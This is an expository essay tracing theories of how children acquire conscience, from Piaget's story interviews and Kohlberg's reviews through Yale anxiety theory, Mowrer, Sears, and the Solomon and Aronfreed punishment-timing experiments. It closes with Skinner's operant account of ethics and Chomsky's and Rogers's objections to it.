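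A reinforcement account's prediction depends on how adults have treated the child. Suppose a girl's mother sighed when the girl accidentally broke a saucer but shouted when she accidentally broke a large vase. The girl has learned to connect "naughty" with the size of the damage, so she should say that John is worse. Now suppose her parents always asked whether she had meant to do it, comforted her after accidents and scolded her for disobedience. She should then choose Henry, however many cups John broke. A girl whose parents did some of each might be torn between the two answers, since she has been scolded both for breaking things and for raiding the cupboard. The account predicts that all children will start with one answer and move to the other only if adults everywhere change how they treat children as they grow.

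Many of the younger children said that John was naughtier because he had broken fifteen cups. They often understood that John had not known about the tray and that Henry was after the jam, but they still judged by the number of cups. Older children said that Henry was worse because he was doing something he should not have done, while John could not have known about the tray. The children who judged by damage were about seven on average, and those who judged by intention were about nine. Piaget found no clear cases of judging by damage after the age of ten.

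Before that age both answers were common, and the same child might judge by damage in one story and by intention in another. A theory of specific habits would predict this inconsistency, but it has a harder time explaining why children shift toward judging by intention as they get older. However, Piaget did not record how the children's parents had reacted to broken things, so his interviews could not rule out that the parents had begun to judge older children more by their intentions. Psychologists in the 1960s tested the reinforcement account more directly, by trying to train children to change their answers.

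The stories are also flawed because both boys broke cups by accident, so the child has to weigh a large accident against a small one that happened while Henry was misbehaving. Later investigators varied the motive and the damage separately. In 1980 Sharon Nelson told children about a boy who throws a ball either to play with his friend or to hit him, and added pictures that made the motive plain. Even three-year-olds took the motive into account, though they also considered whether the friend got hurt. Young children tend to give more weight to outcomes than older children do, but they consider intention more than their answers about the cups suggest.

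### The rotten bridge

In another of Piaget's stories, a boy steals some apples and runs away across a rotten bridge, which breaks, and he falls into the water. Piaget asked children whether the boy would have fallen in if he had not stolen the apples. Of the six-year-olds, 86 percent treated the fall as a punishment, compared with 34 percent of children aged eleven and twelve. Piaget called this belief immanent justice, meaning that punishment comes from things themselves. Hartshorne and May had come across the same idea in America, and their knowledge tests included the true-or-false statement that anyone who eats stolen apples will have a stomach ache.

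Most of these children have never had a bridge collapse under them after they stole something, so they can't have learned the belief from that experience, but they could have learned it from people. Adults regularly scold children for misdeeds, and a parent whose child trips while running indoors may say that it serves her right. A conditioning theorist would say that the child has come to expect something bad after doing wrong and has generalized this expectation. Piaget's explanation was fairly similar. He thought that children who live under adult authority extend it to nature and suppose that objects enforce the rules as their parents do.

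### Constraint and cooperation

Piaget and the behaviorists thus agreed that a young child's morality comes largely from adults, but they disagreed about what happens next. According to the Centre Jean Piaget's short account of the book, *Le jugement moral chez l’enfant*, Piaget based his explanation on a distinction between two kinds of respect. Unilateral respect is what a small child feels for an adult, who gives orders and cannot be argued with. It leads to a morality of constraint, in which being good means obeying. Mutual respect develops between children who cooperate as equals and leads to a morality in which rules are agreements and fairness matters more than obedience.

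The game of marbles shows how this might happen. If two boys disagree about whether a shot counts, neither can give the other an order, as a father can when he tells his daughter to go to bed, whether or not she sees the point of the rule. Each boy has to see the game from the other's side to find reasons the other might accept. A boy who claims an extra turn can expect his opponent to claim one later. Piaget thought that, over many such disputes, children come to see that a rule is fair if it treats the players alike, and begin to ask what a person meant to do as well as what happened. He expected this change at about eight to ten, unless very coercive adults or a lack of playmates held it back. He wrote that the sense of justice needs only the "mutual respect and solidarity which holds among children themselves."

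A behaviorist could describe the same disputes differently. If a boy cheats, his friends stop playing with him, which should make him cheat less. On this account, other children train him just as his parents do, and possibly better, because they react at once. Piaget would reply that such training explains why the boy takes turns but not why he comes to think taking turns is fair. He regarded norms of justice as principles with a logic of their own, which children work out when they deal with each other as equals. To decide between the two descriptions, we would need to know whether a boy who has learned fairness at marbles can apply it to a problem nobody has ever rewarded or punished him for.

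### What later research made of Piaget

By the late 1960s investigators had tested many of these claims, and Kohlberg's *Moral Development* reviews the results. Kohlberg was not neutral, since he was developing his own stage theory to replace Piaget's, but he reported results both for and against the claims.

Some of the age trends held in Western, Asian and aboriginal cultures, including American Indian and Malaysian groups. Older children gave more weight to intentions than younger ones did, were more aware that people can disagree about right and wrong, and were less likely to say that an act is bad because it leads to punishment. Children with permissive parents started from the same concern with punishment as other children. Kohlberg thought that hearing about teachers, police and other people's parents was enough to produce this concern. He concluded that particular methods of discipline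 can speed up or slow down the change but do not cause it. Trends common to several cultures are evidence against the idea that children simply copy local values. They are weaker evidence against reinforcement in general, because adults in many cultures may expect more of children as they get older.

Piaget's idea that young children regard rules as sacred held up less well. American children did become less rigid about the rules of games between five and twelve, but over the same years they became more rigid about moral rules and laws. Kohlberg thought young children ignore intentions because they are preoccupied with consequences, and that reverence for rules plays little part. In a story he and two colleagues told children, a boy watches his baby brother carefully while their mother is out, but she spanks him when she returns. Most four-year-olds said the boy was bad because he got punished.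 By seven, a majority said he was good in spite of the spanking. The four-year-olds used "bad" much as a conditioning theory would predict, as a word for whatever comes before a punishment. A conditioning theorist then has to explain how, within about three years, most children come to judge the act separately from the punishment.

Piaget's explanation of the change received the least support. Investigators did not find that children who participated more in peer groups were ahead on the kinds of judgment he had studied, or that children generally moved from obeying adults to siding with their friends. Kohlberg kept the idea of a universal sequence but widened the explanation to include practice in taking other people's points of view anywhere, including at home and at school.

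## Conscience as learned anxiety, 1939–1970

In the late 1930s, a group of psychologists at Yale's Institute of Human Relations proposed that anxiety is what a child carries from her early training into new situations. Hull was developing his theory of drives and habits at the institute, and the group took Freud and Pavlov equally seriously.

Maccoby (1992), in *The Role of Parents in the Socialization of Children*, describes what the Yale psychologists borrowed from Freud. Freud thought that a small child loves her parents and depends on them, but gets angry when they stop her from doing what she wants, and fears that she will lose their love because of her anger. She resolves the conflict by identifying with her parents. She adopts their standards and from then on carries an internal version of her parents, the superego, which helps her control her impulses. The Yale psychologists thought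 much of this was right and wanted to restate it in terms they could test. Maccoby points out that learning theory alone might have led them to study how children learn manners or learn to share toys. Because of Freud, they studied weaning, toilet training, aggression, dependency and conscience.

### How care and punishment produce a conscience

The Yale account begins with a mother's care for her child. Her face and voice regularly accompany food and comfort, so her approval becomes a secondary reinforcer. Losing that approval becomes unpleasant because her absence or coldness has often coincided with discomfort.

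O. Hobart Mowrer, one of the Yale group, thought this could also explain why children copy their parents when the parents are out of the room. He taught birds to talk by saying a word whenever he fed them, until they came to like the sound of it. When a bird alone in its cage happened to make a similar noise, it heard something it liked and was more likely to make the noise again. For the same reason, a girl playing alone might repeat her mother's "good girl," or even her "No, naughty!"

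A child who copies her mother's words may still reach for a forbidden toy. To explain what would stop her, the Yale psychologists relied on punishment and the anxiety it leaves behind. They had to show that anxiety, like hunger, could drive an animal to act, and that relief from it could reinforce the action. Neal Miller did this in *Studies of Fear as an Acquirable Drive* (1948). He gave rats shocks in a white compartment and let them escape into a black one. Then he stopped the shocks and closed the door between the compartments, which a rat could now open only by turning a small wheel. About half the rats learned to turn it. Since there was no longer any shock to escape, Miller concluded that they were escaping their fear of the white compartment.

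### Mowrer's two factors

Mowrer had been working on a related puzzle since 1939. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, describes a typical experiment. A gate opens at one end of a six-foot alley, and five seconds later the floor gives the rat a shock unless it has already reached the far end. Rats usually learn to run in time. But a rat that runs in time gets no shock and no food, so it is hard to see what reinforces the running.

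Mowrer's answer, which he set out fully in 1947, was that two kinds of learning take place. Through classical conditioning, the rat comes to fear the opening of the gate because it has preceded shocks. Through drive reduction, the rat learns to run, because running takes it away from the place it fears and the drop in fear reinforces the running.

He extended this to punishment. In the alley, the gate opens whatever the rat does, but in punishment the animal's own behavior produces the warning. Suppose the girl reaches for the lamp. She sees it getting closer and feels her arm stretch out, and then her father shouts. After a few such episodes, the sight and feeling of reaching make her anxious. If she then pulls her hand back or turns to a picture book, her anxiety falls. In a passage that Solomon quotes, Mowrer wrote that such relief reinforces "whatever action (or inaction) eliminates the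 fear."

This was the best explanation behaviorists had yet given of why children behave when no adult is present. A father's presence is a cue that disappears when he leaves the room, but a child can't reach for something without sensing that she is reaching. Church concluded from the animal experiments that an unpleasant stimulus suppresses an act more when the act triggers it, as the theory requires.

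Mowrer used the same reasoning to separate resistance to temptation from guilt. If a parent punishes a child as she starts to do something, the anxiety attaches to starting, and she will tend to hold back. If the parent punishes her after she has finished, the anxiety attaches to having done it, so next time she may go ahead and feel bad afterward. A theory in which a single superego produces both restraint and guilt gives no reason to expect a child to show one without the other.

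But reaching for the fire engine feels much like reaching for the toys on the floor, which the girl is free to play with. If the feeling in her arm alone caused her anxiety, she would hesitate over every toy in the room. The anxiety must also depend on the object and what the man said about it, and Mowrer's two factors do not explain how she combines these with the movement.

Learned fear should also fade each time a child starts to reach for the lamp and nobody shouts. Solomon thought punishment would last longer if the animal also learned something to do instead. A brief shock makes a rat let go of a lever by reflex, so the rat will press again once its fear fades. He proposed keeping the shock on until the rat huddled in a corner, so that it would have to lose both its fear and a habit of huddling before it pressed again. He had not tried this, but he cited a 1943 experiment in which Whiting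 and Mowrer punished rats for taking one route to food and then rewarded them for taking another. The rats never went back to the old route. The equivalent for a parent would be to give the child a toy when taking the lamp away.

There was also evidence that fear learned in one place is weaker in another. Miller and his colleagues used shocks to stop rats from running down an alley to food, then put them in a similar alley, where they started running again. The desire for food carried over to the new alley better than the fear did. If children are like this, a girl in a strange room will still want the toys but will be less restrained. Solomon thought the comparison was unfair, because the rats had practiced running the whole length of the alley to the food but had never had to run any particular distance to escape the shock. He guessed that equal training would remove the difference.

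### Eysenck and the introvert's conscience

Mowrer explained differences in conscience mainly by differences in what parents do. Hans Eysenck, a psychologist in London, argued in a 1960 symposium on moral values in the *British Journal of Educational Psychology* that it also matters how easily the child is conditioned. He described conscience as a conditioned reflex, and thought that words such as "bad" and "naughty" carry a child's anxiety from the acts that adults have punished to other acts. He believed introverts form conditioned responses faster than extraverts because their brains are normally more aroused. If so, the same upbringing should give an introvert a stronger conscience, and criminals should tend to be extraverts.

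The main support for the first step came from Cyril Franks, who paired a tone with a puff of air to the eye and found that introverts learned to blink at the tone more readily. Later experiments gave mixed results, and Eysenck came to think that the difference appears only under certain conditions, such as when the puff is weak. A more serious difficulty is that people who quickly learn to blink at a tone are not reliably quick to learn other conditioned responses, such as sweating at a signal for shock. If there is no general readiness to condition, how quickly a child learns to blink at a tone is weak evidence of how the child will respond to scolding.

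The prediction about criminals was not well supported either. Many studies found that prisoners were no more extraverted than other people, although impulsiveness, which Eysenck had at first counted as part of extraversion, is associated with offending.

His idea that poor conditioning leads to crime has more support. In *Association of Poor Childhood Fear Conditioning and Adult Crime* (2010), Yu Gao, Adrian Raine and colleagues used records of three-year-olds in Mauritius who had heard a tone paired with an unpleasant noise while experimenters measured how much their skin sweated. Twenty years later, 137 of the children had criminal convictions. As a group, these 137 had shown no sign of learning to fear the tone, whereas a group of 274 similar children without convictions had learned to fear it. Since the test took place so many years earlier, the crimes cannot have caused the poor conditioning.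 But poor conditioning could be a sign of some other difference in the brain that leads to crime. The result also does not show that introverts have stronger consciences.

### What 379 mothers said

Robert Sears, who had helped develop the Yale approach, applied it to ordinary families. For *Patterns of Child Rearing* (1957), he, Maccoby and Harry Levin had interviewers question 379 mothers of kindergarten children in two Boston suburbs. They rated each child's conscience from the mother's account of what the child did after misbehaving. Children who came and confessed, or were miserable until they had made up, scored higher than those who hid or denied what they had done. The ratings are therefore closer to a measure of guilt than of resistance to temptation.

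They expected withdrawal of love to be especially effective. A mother who turns away or says that she doesn't want to look at a naughty girl takes away something the child has learned to need. The child can get a little of it back by acting like her mother, which includes criticizing herself as her mother would. A spanking instead gives her a reason to avoid her mother. DePalma (1972), in *The Effects of Social Class, Moral Orientation, and Severity of Punishment*, summarizes their conclusion in similar terms. The technique should work only for a mother who is usually affectionate, since otherwise there is little love to withdraw.

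The interviews mostly fit the theory. Among warm mothers, those who often withdrew love were the most likely to describe a child with a strong conscience. Withdrawing love brought no such advantage among cold mothers and made little difference across the whole group. Sears, Maccoby and Levin wrote that the unhappy effects of punishment ran "like a dismal thread" through their findings. Mothers who relied heavily on physical punishment reported a strong conscience in their children only about half as often as mothers who seldom used it, and they described more aggressive children.

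In 1960, the psychologist Winfred Hill suggested a simpler explanation that did not involve identification. A spanking ends quickly whatever the child does next, but withdrawal of love usually continues until the child apologizes or promises to be good, so its end reinforces apologizing. If Hill was right, Sears and his colleagues may have found out how children learn to apologize, and children who apologize have not necessarily adopted their mothers' standards.

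It is also doubtful that the interviews reveal much about children. The same mother described both her discipline and her child's conscience, and a mother who likes to think of herself as gentle may also like to think of her child as honest. Burton, Whiting and colleagues report in *Socialization* that studies comparing what parents said about their methods with what observers saw them do found no more agreement than chance would produce. They also mention findings that a mother's warmth went with a strong conscience in boys but a weak one in girls, which they found hard to believe without further investigation. Maccoby recalls that she and her colleagues had independent assessments of the children's personalities, but found so few connections between these and the mothers' accounts that they published almost nothing about them.

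The finding on physical punishment has held up best. Gershoff combined the results of many studies in *Corporal Punishment by Parents and Associated Child Behaviors and Experiences* and found that physical punishment is associated with greater immediate compliance, but also with more aggression and less moral internalization. One would expect this if smacking mainly teaches a child to be careful around whoever does it. However, the studies are correlational, and difficult children may provoke more smacks.

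Sears tried again with Lucy Rau and Richard Alpert in *Identification and Child Rearing* (1965), using better measures but only forty preschool children. They interviewed both parents, watched mothers and children together, and put the children in situations that tempted them to break a rule. In one, an experimenter asked a child to guard a hamster in an open box, then left the child alone with attractive toys. When the child turned to the toys, the hamster dropped out of sight through a false floor, and observers recorded the child's reaction. If children acquire a conscience by identifying with a parent, resistance to temptation, guilt and other grown-up behavior should tend to occur together in the same children. By Maccoby's account, the results did not support this prediction.

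Maccoby thinks these results fell short of the Yale group's hopes but disproved neither Freud nor learning theory, which were probably less compatible than anyone admitted at the time. Kohlberg gave more weight to such failures and used them in arguing that conscience is not a product of early training.

### The puppies and the horsemeat

Mowrer's prediction about timing was easier to test, because an experimenter can decide exactly when to punish. Richard Solomon, at the University of Pennsylvania, began with dogs. On February 28, 1962, he gave a lecture at Vassar on "Conscience and Resistance to Temptation in Dogs and Children," and the following year he described some preliminary observations to psychologists. His group had swatted puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. When the puppies later had only horsemeat, he reported, they would starve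 to death rather than touch it. He mentioned these observations partly to challenge Skinner's view that punishment suppresses behavior only temporarily.

The full experiment appeared in 1968 as *Some Effects of Delay of Punishment on Resistance to Temptation in Dogs*, by Solomon, Lucille Turner and Michael Lessac. The experimenter offered hungry puppies horsemeat, which they loved, and dry chow, which they liked less. If a puppy went for the meat, he hit it on the nose with a rolled-up newspaper. He hit some puppies as soon as they touched the meat, others after five seconds of eating, and others after fifteen. All three groups learned to leave the meat alone while he sat there. Then he left the hungry puppies in the room with a large helping of horsemeat and a very small one of chow, and watched from outside.

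| When the experimenter had punished | How long the puppies typically held out alone |
|---|---|
| At first touch | Just over two weeks |
| After 5 seconds of eating | About 8 days |
| After 15 seconds of eating | About 3 minutes |

The puppies also behaved differently when they finally gave in. Those he had punished at first touch approached the meat uneasily but seemed comfortable once they were eating it. Those he had punished late went to it quickly and then seemed frightened. Mowrer had predicted both patterns. But the second group's fear need not have been guilt, since they had learned that a blow comes some seconds into the meal, and that is enough to explain it.

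### The boys and the toys

Justin Aronfreed, at the same university, ran a similar experiment with Arthur Reber, published as *Internalized Behavioral Suppression and the Timing of Social Punishment* (1965). On each trial, an experimenter put an attractive toy and a dull one in front of a fourth- or fifth-grade boy and asked him to pick one up and talk about it. If he chose the attractive toy, the experimenter told him sternly that it was for older boys. Some boys heard this as they reached for the toy, and others only after they had picked it up. The experimenter then set out a new pair of toys and left the room, and the investigators could tell afterward whether the boy had handled the attractive one.

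About a quarter of the boys in the first group had done so, compared with about 70 percent in the second and about 80 percent in a comparison group that the experimenter had not punished. A delay of a few seconds had removed most of the effect of punishment, though both punished groups had heard the same words about the same kind of toy.

This is the strongest evidence for the anxiety theory in children, but it has another possible explanation. The timing of a rebuke determines which of a child's sensations it follows, and it also helps the child work out what the rebuke is for. A boy who hears "no" as he reaches for a toy can be fairly sure that he is not supposed to take it, while a boy who hears it when he is already holding the toy might think that he has held it too long or said something silly about it.

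Parents rarely punish as promptly as these experimenters did, but they can tell the child what she did wrong, which Solomon could not do with his puppies.

### Giving a reason

In *Effectiveness of Punishment as an Interaction of Intensity, Timing, Agent Nurturance, and Cognitive Structuring* (1969), Ross Parke tested how much an explanation matters. He studied boys in the first and second grades, using much the same procedure as Aronfreed and Reber, with a buzzer as part of the punishment. He varied four things: whether the punishment came early or late, whether the buzzer was loud or soft, whether the experimenter had been friendly beforehand, and whether the boys were given a reason for the rule. He told some boys only that they should not touch certain toys, and explained to others that he had no more toys like these and that they might break or wear out. He then left the boys alone with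 the toys.

When the boys were given no reason to leave the toys alone, the results fit anxiety theory. Early punishment worked better than late punishment, and a loud buzzer worked better than a soft one. Punishment also worked better if the experimenter had been friendly, perhaps because the boys then had some approval to lose. Boys who had heard a reason touched the toys less overall, and the timing of the punishment mattered much less for them.

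This result is hard to reconcile with Mowrer's theory, in which timing matters because anxiety attaches to whatever the child senses just before the punishment. The late-punished boys who heard the explanation still picked up the toy first and heard the buzzer afterward. Their anxiety should therefore still have attached to holding the toy, and they should have been as ready to reach for it as before. They were less ready, so something other than the order of sensations was holding them back.

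A conditioning theorist could reply that words are stimuli too. When a mother says at six o'clock, "You broke the lamp at lunchtime," she reminds the child of the act, and her anger immediately follows the thought of it. This reply is reasonable and explains how delayed discipline can work. Burton and colleagues cite experiments in which clear labels for behavior helped children transfer what they had learned to new situations. But if the reply is right, anxiety attaches to the child's idea of what she did. She may think of the same act as "touching the lamp," "disobeying Mommy" or "breaking something that can't be replaced," and her anxiety will spread to different things in each case. The theory therefore needs an account of how children understand acts, which conditioning theorists had hoped to do without.

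All the boys in Parke's experiment heard the buzzer, so it does not show that reasons can replace punishment. *Disciplining young children*, a review written for pediatricians, concluded that under most circumstances explanations and instructions do not change young children's problem behavior. The kind of reason may also matter. In later work, summarized in 1974, Parke found that three-year-olds responded better to hearing that a toy might break than to hearing that it belonged to someone else, whereas the second reason worked well with five-year-olds. So a girl who says "It's his" may be giving a reason that would have meant much less to her a year or two earlier.

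### Aronfreed makes room for thought

Aronfreed had run into the same problem in his own laboratory. In further experiments, he punished boys several seconds after they picked up the toy, a delay that normally weakened the punishment's effect. The delayed punishment worked much better when he also explained why the toy was off limits, particularly if he told the boy that he should not have wanted to pick it up.

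He worked out the consequences in *Conduct and Conscience* (1968). He kept the Yale group's idea that anxiety and relief from it motivate the child, and added pleasant feelings, including those that come from seeing another person pleased. But he no longer tied these feelings only to sensations of movement. They could also attach to a child's thoughts about what she is doing, what she intends and what will follow. Her control over an act is internalized when feelings attached to her own movements or thoughts are enough to govern it without outside reward or penalty. He reserved the word "conscience" for cases in which the child also evaluates the act. By this definition, Solomon's puppies had internalized control over their eating without having a conscience.

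Aronfreed also doubted that conscience was one thing. He explained self-criticism by the order of events in a scolding. A child who has broken something waits anxiously for her mother's reaction, and by the time her mother says "That was careless," the worst is nearly over. The child comes to associate the words with relief, so the next time she says them to herself to feel better. She learns to make amends in a different way, from parents who expect her to put things right. To study both responses, Aronfreed had children push through a formation of toy soldiers to rescue a nurse doll, then looked at how they reacted to a mishap. DePalma used a version of this game with 128 eight-year-old boys, who lost Tootsie Rolls as punishment, and agreed that self-criticism and reparation are separate responses. He also found that the experimenter's earlier punishments strongly influenced how the boys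 later punished themselves, and took this as a sign of imitation.

In 1961 Aronfreed had similarly divided parents' discipline into methods that make a child alert to punishment, such as shouting and hitting, and methods that can produce a reaction that doesn't depend on the threat of punishment, such as explaining or showing disappointment. He called the second group "induction," a term that Martin Hoffman later narrowed to pointing out how an act affects other people.

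These changes let the theory accommodate Parke's results, but they made its predictions depend on how a child understood her punishment, which the theory did not explain. Two girls whose fathers shout at them at the same moment as they reach for a lamp might learn different lessons if one thinks that lamps are dangerous and the other thinks that her father wants her to ask first. To predict what either girl will do about the fire engine, Aronfreed would have to know how she had understood the shout. His theory described how feelings become attached to such thoughts, but not why four-year-olds and ten-year-olds think differently about right and wrong.

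## Skinner's operant account of ethics, 1948–1991

Aronfreed's theory was based on anxiety but also gave thoughts a role. Skinner did not accept either as the cause of good conduct. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he argued that "anxiety" only names the way people tend to behave in certain circumstances, so changing its supposed effects requires changing those circumstances. He traced morality to how people reward and punish one another, and he first described how a community might do this well in a novel.

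### Lollipops and soup

*Walden Two* (1948) is set in an imaginary community whose founder, Frazier, shows it to visitors, including Burris, a psychologist who narrates the book, and Castle, a philosopher who objects to most of what he hears. Frazier explains that the community has a code of conduct, but nobody can foresee every situation a child will meet. Its teachers therefore give children techniques of self-control so they can work out for themselves how to behave well. This ethical training ends by the age of six.

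In one lesson, each child of three or four gets a lollipop dusted with powdered sugar, so that a single lick will show. The child may eat it later in the day only if it is still unlicked. The teachers first ask the children to notice how they behave while they look at the lollipops. Then they hide the lollipops, ask the children whether they feel happier or less tense, and start an interesting game. Afterward they mention the candy again, so that the children can see how much the game helped. When the teachers repeat the lesson a day or so later, the children run to put the lollipops in their lockers. Later, they have to wear the lollipops around their necks for a few hours and learn to ignore them.

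In another lesson, children come home tired and hungry from a long walk and have to stand for five minutes in front of bowls of hot soup. At first they may joke or sing to pass the time. At a later stage they must keep silent. After that, the teachers toss a coin, and half the children sit down to eat while the others wait five more minutes. If a child can't cope, the teachers go back a step.

Hartshorne and May's results had suggested that parents would have to train honesty separately for every kind of situation. Skinner's lessons could make this unnecessary, because a child who has learned to put temptation out of sight can do it with candy, an answer sheet or another child's toy. But a patient thief could use the same techniques, so Skinner still had to explain why children would use self-control to keep rules. Frazier admits that the control ultimately rests with society.

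Castle calls the lessons "sadistic tyranny." Frazier replies that they are much milder than the frustrations children meet by accident elsewhere, and says the community tests all its methods experimentally. Burris privately suspects that Frazier is relying on faith. Readers have more reason than Burris to doubt Frazier's claims, because Skinner invented the children and their progress.

### Why groups praise and blame

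*Science and Human Behavior* explains why a group controls its members' conduct. When a boy takes a girl's toy, he gains something and she loses it. He might do the same to any other child, so they all have a reason to stop him. They call his grabbing "bad" and punish him for it, and they call his sharing "good." Skinner concluded that people usually call an act good or right because it reinforces the rest of the group, and that they call an act bad or wrong when the others find it aversive.

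Skinner allowed for exceptions. A group may keep condemning an act long after it has stopped doing harm, or may have started condemning it because of a coincidence. Its members may also disagree, because the same act can help some of them and hurt others.

Under this control, each child has to leave alone toys she could have grabbed, but she also belongs to the group that stops everyone else from grabbing hers. Skinner thought that these losses and gains could roughly balance. The idea resembles Piaget's account of boys arguing over marbles, except that nobody has to understand why the arrangement is fair.

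When the group is absent, a child has to control her own behavior. Skinner defined self-control as doing one thing that makes another less or more likely, such as covering one's mouth to stop a laugh or walking away from a quarrel. A girl who has often been scolded for grabbing may learn to relieve her unease about a tempting toy by moving to the other end of the room, where she is less likely to grab it.

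Mowrer had explained restraint in nearly the same way, although the children in Skinner's account have more techniques than pulling back a hand. Both explanations rely on earlier punishment. Skinner called punishment the principal variable responsible for self-control, even though he wanted parents to stop using it.

### The case against punishment

Skinner's main complaint about punishment was that it doesn't remove the tendency to misbehave. After an experimenter stops feeding a rat for pressing a lever, the rat makes a fairly predictable number of further presses before it gives up. If the experimenter punishes the first few presses, the rat slows down. But when the punishment stops, the rat speeds up again and eventually makes as many presses as it would have made without punishment. Skinner also cited Thorndike's later experiments with people, in which hearing "right" made an answer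 more likely but hearing "wrong" did not make it less likely.

Skinner illustrated the effects of punishment with the example of a child whose mother pinches him for giggling in church. The pinch stops the giggling because it sets off reactions incompatible with laughing. The next time, starting to giggle makes him uneasy, and he learns to hold still instead. But each time he avoids a pinch, the unease weakens a little. Eventually he giggles again, and his mother has to pinch him again.

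Skinner was wrong to suggest that the effect of punishment is always temporary. Solomon's puppies are evidence against this view, and the behavior analysts Nathan Azrin and William Holz concluded in a 1966 review of animal experiments that very intense punishment can suppress an act more or less permanently. Still, few parents would want to use punishment that intense.

Skinner's argument about the side effects of punishment holds up better. Punishment makes people want to escape or retaliate, and it can leave a child anxious whenever she feels an impulse her parents have punished. The anxiety theorists thought a child needed some of this anxiety to have a conscience. Skinner considered it harmful and thought parents could get good behavior without it. They could ignore a tantrum thrown for attention, wait for the child to outgrow a phase, or praise her for doing something incompatible with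 the misbehavior. He thought parents kept punishing because it stops the misbehavior at once, which reinforces their use of punishment.

Ignoring misbehavior works only if the parent controls what reinforces it. A girl who takes her brother's toy has the toy whether or not her mother pays attention. Her mother could instead praise her for asking or taking turns, but would have to make these more rewarding than grabbing.

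### Telling the truth at a cost

Most parents also tell their children what to do. Behaviorists call the relation between an act and its consequences a contingency. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), Skinner distinguished behavior that contingencies have shaped directly from behavior that follows a rule. He used "rule" to mean a verbal description of contingencies, such as advice, an instruction or a law. *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) gives the example of a child using a knife dangerously. He might learn to use it properly by cutting himself, or his parents might show him what happens when people use a knife in different ways and teach him never to cut toward himself. The rule spares him the injury, but it works only because he has already learned to respond to instructions.

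Moral rules can summarize contingencies in the same way. A group may reinforce its members for telling the truth, returning favors and encouraging others to do the same. In another passage from his 1953 book, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, Skinner described the Golden Rule as a general statement of the behavior such a group supports.

Suppose a wheel comes off the fire engine while the girl is playing with it alone. When the man comes back and asks what happened, she could say it was already broken, and he would probably believe her. Instead she says, "I broke it," and he puts all the toys away.

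Direct experience could explain her honesty. Her parents may usually have found out when she lied, and been angrier about the lie than about the damage. They may also have thanked her for owning up. But the same words can be honest or a lie, which complicates this explanation. "It was already broken" is a lie only if it wasn't. Skinner suggested that a child who is punished for lying comes to react to the whole situation, including the mismatch between what happened and what she is saying. Her palms may sweat as she starts to lie, and telling the truth brings relief.

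A rule could also explain why the girl confessed. She may never have confessed before, but her grandmother may have told her always to tell the truth, even if it gets her into trouble. If following her grandmother's advice has usually turned out well, she may follow it this time.

These histories lead to different predictions. If confessing begins to bring severe punishment, a girl who learned honesty from its consequences should gradually stop confessing. A girl who is following her grandmother's rule might continue for longer, because her honesty depends partly on how well her grandmother's other advice has worked. Mark Galizio tested something similar in *Contingency-Shaped and Rule-Governed Behavior* (1979), where he gave adults instructions about how often to turn a handle to avoid losing money. When the instructions became inaccurate, people kept following them until they began to lose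 money by doing so. If children are similar, a rule can get a child to tell the truth the first time, but she will need some approval or relief to keep telling it when honesty has unpleasant consequences.

Skinner did not think following a rule meant internalizing it. In "The Question of Control," a chapter of *About Behaviorism* (1974), he pointed out that people were punishing one another long before anyone stated rules, so a child could learn to behave acceptably without knowing any. He also denied that people act because they know or feel that something is right, arguing that the same history produces both the feeling and the act.

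This leaves little room for judgment, which Kohlberg considered part of having a conscience. If the girl says, "He would have blamed somebody else," Skinner would treat her reason as something she had learned to say, which might then influence her as a rule does. He could be right, but he would need to know a great deal about her past to show it. Without that knowledge, his theory can explain what a child does equally well whether she lies or confesses.

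### What reinforces and what is good

In the chapter on values in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner wrote that "Good things are positive reinforcers" and that the things we call bad are negative reinforcers, which we are reinforced for escaping. A child can still enjoy something that is morally wrong. Taking a toy reinforces the boy who takes it, but the group calls it bad because of its effect on others.

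He analyzed "ought" in a similar way. In his 1953 book, he had divided "You ought to take an umbrella" into three factual claims: you like to keep dry, an umbrella will keep you dry in the rain, and it is going to rain. "You ought to love your neighbor" becomes the claims that other people's approval reinforces you and that your group approves of loving one's neighbor. He added that people mostly use sentences like the second as concealed commands.

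The linguist Noam Chomsky, who had attacked Skinner's theory of language in 1959, objected to these translations in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* (1971). Skinner had translated "You ought to read *David Copperfield*" as "You will be reinforced if you read *David Copperfield*." Chomsky replied that this can only mean you would enjoy the book. He argued that the translation explains nothing because "reinforce" no longer has its laboratory meaning.

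That seems right about *David Copperfield*, but the umbrella example is better because it separates claims we could check one at a time. Skinner's translation of moral statements has a different problem. A girl may know that all her friends approve of excluding a classmate and still wonder whether she ought to do it. If "ought" only referred to her friends' approval, she would have nothing left to wonder about. Skinner could say that she has also learned to care about her parents' approval, which may well be why she hesitates, but she could then ask whether her parents are right.

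Chomsky also argued that Skinner had no grounds for condemning even a concentration camp. He imagined a well-run one in which the inmates spy on each other and the threat of death is so effective that everyone behaves "well" and nobody is ever punished. This is unfair to Skinner, who had written in 1953 that controlling people by threatening to punish them is aversive by definition. By that standard, the inmates' lives would be full of aversive stimuli.

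In another of Chomsky's examples, which is harder for Skinner to answer, a government leaves dissenters unpunished but gives the good jobs to people who say what it wants to hear. Skinner knew that rewards could serve bad purposes. He observed that citizens who resent a tax will happily buy state lottery tickets, although the government gets their money either way. So he needed some standard other than the absence of punishment.

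Skinner proposed the survival of the culture as the standard for judging its practices. Practices that make a group stronger tend to last, and he thought slavery and despotism weaken a group in the long run by making people less productive and inventive. Chomsky asked whether a culture has survived if it changes a great deal, and whether anyone should want a Nazi Reich to last a thousand years. Skinner had already conceded in 1953 that a group might sometimes survive only by making its members unhappy or enslaving many of them. He replied that nobody has to choose survival as a value. In his view, people's histories lead them to favor certain practices, and science can make them more responsive to long-term consequences.

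This reply helps explain how people come to have values, but it does not tell them which values to have. Skinner acknowledged that his account did not answer ethical questions "in the spirit in which they are usually asked." A psychologist who only described moral behavior could reasonably leave those questions unanswered, but Skinner also recommended ways of raising children and organizing society, so he needed to say why their results would be good.

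### Who chooses the contingencies

The psychotherapist Carl Rogers raised a related objection when he debated Skinner in the journal *Science* in 1956. He argued that somebody has to choose the goals before a science of behavior can serve them, and that science cannot make this choice. Skinner answered that the people who choose are also products of their environments, and that nobody can avoid the problem by refusing to control others. A parent who decides not to influence her daughter, for example, leaves her to the influence of classmates, advertisers and chance.

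As safeguards, Skinner proposed dividing control among many institutions, so that no single one could dominate, and requiring the people who design a culture to live in it. He relied most on what he called countercontrol, in which people who dislike how others treat them resist or leave. Citizens can vote out a government, and workers can strike.

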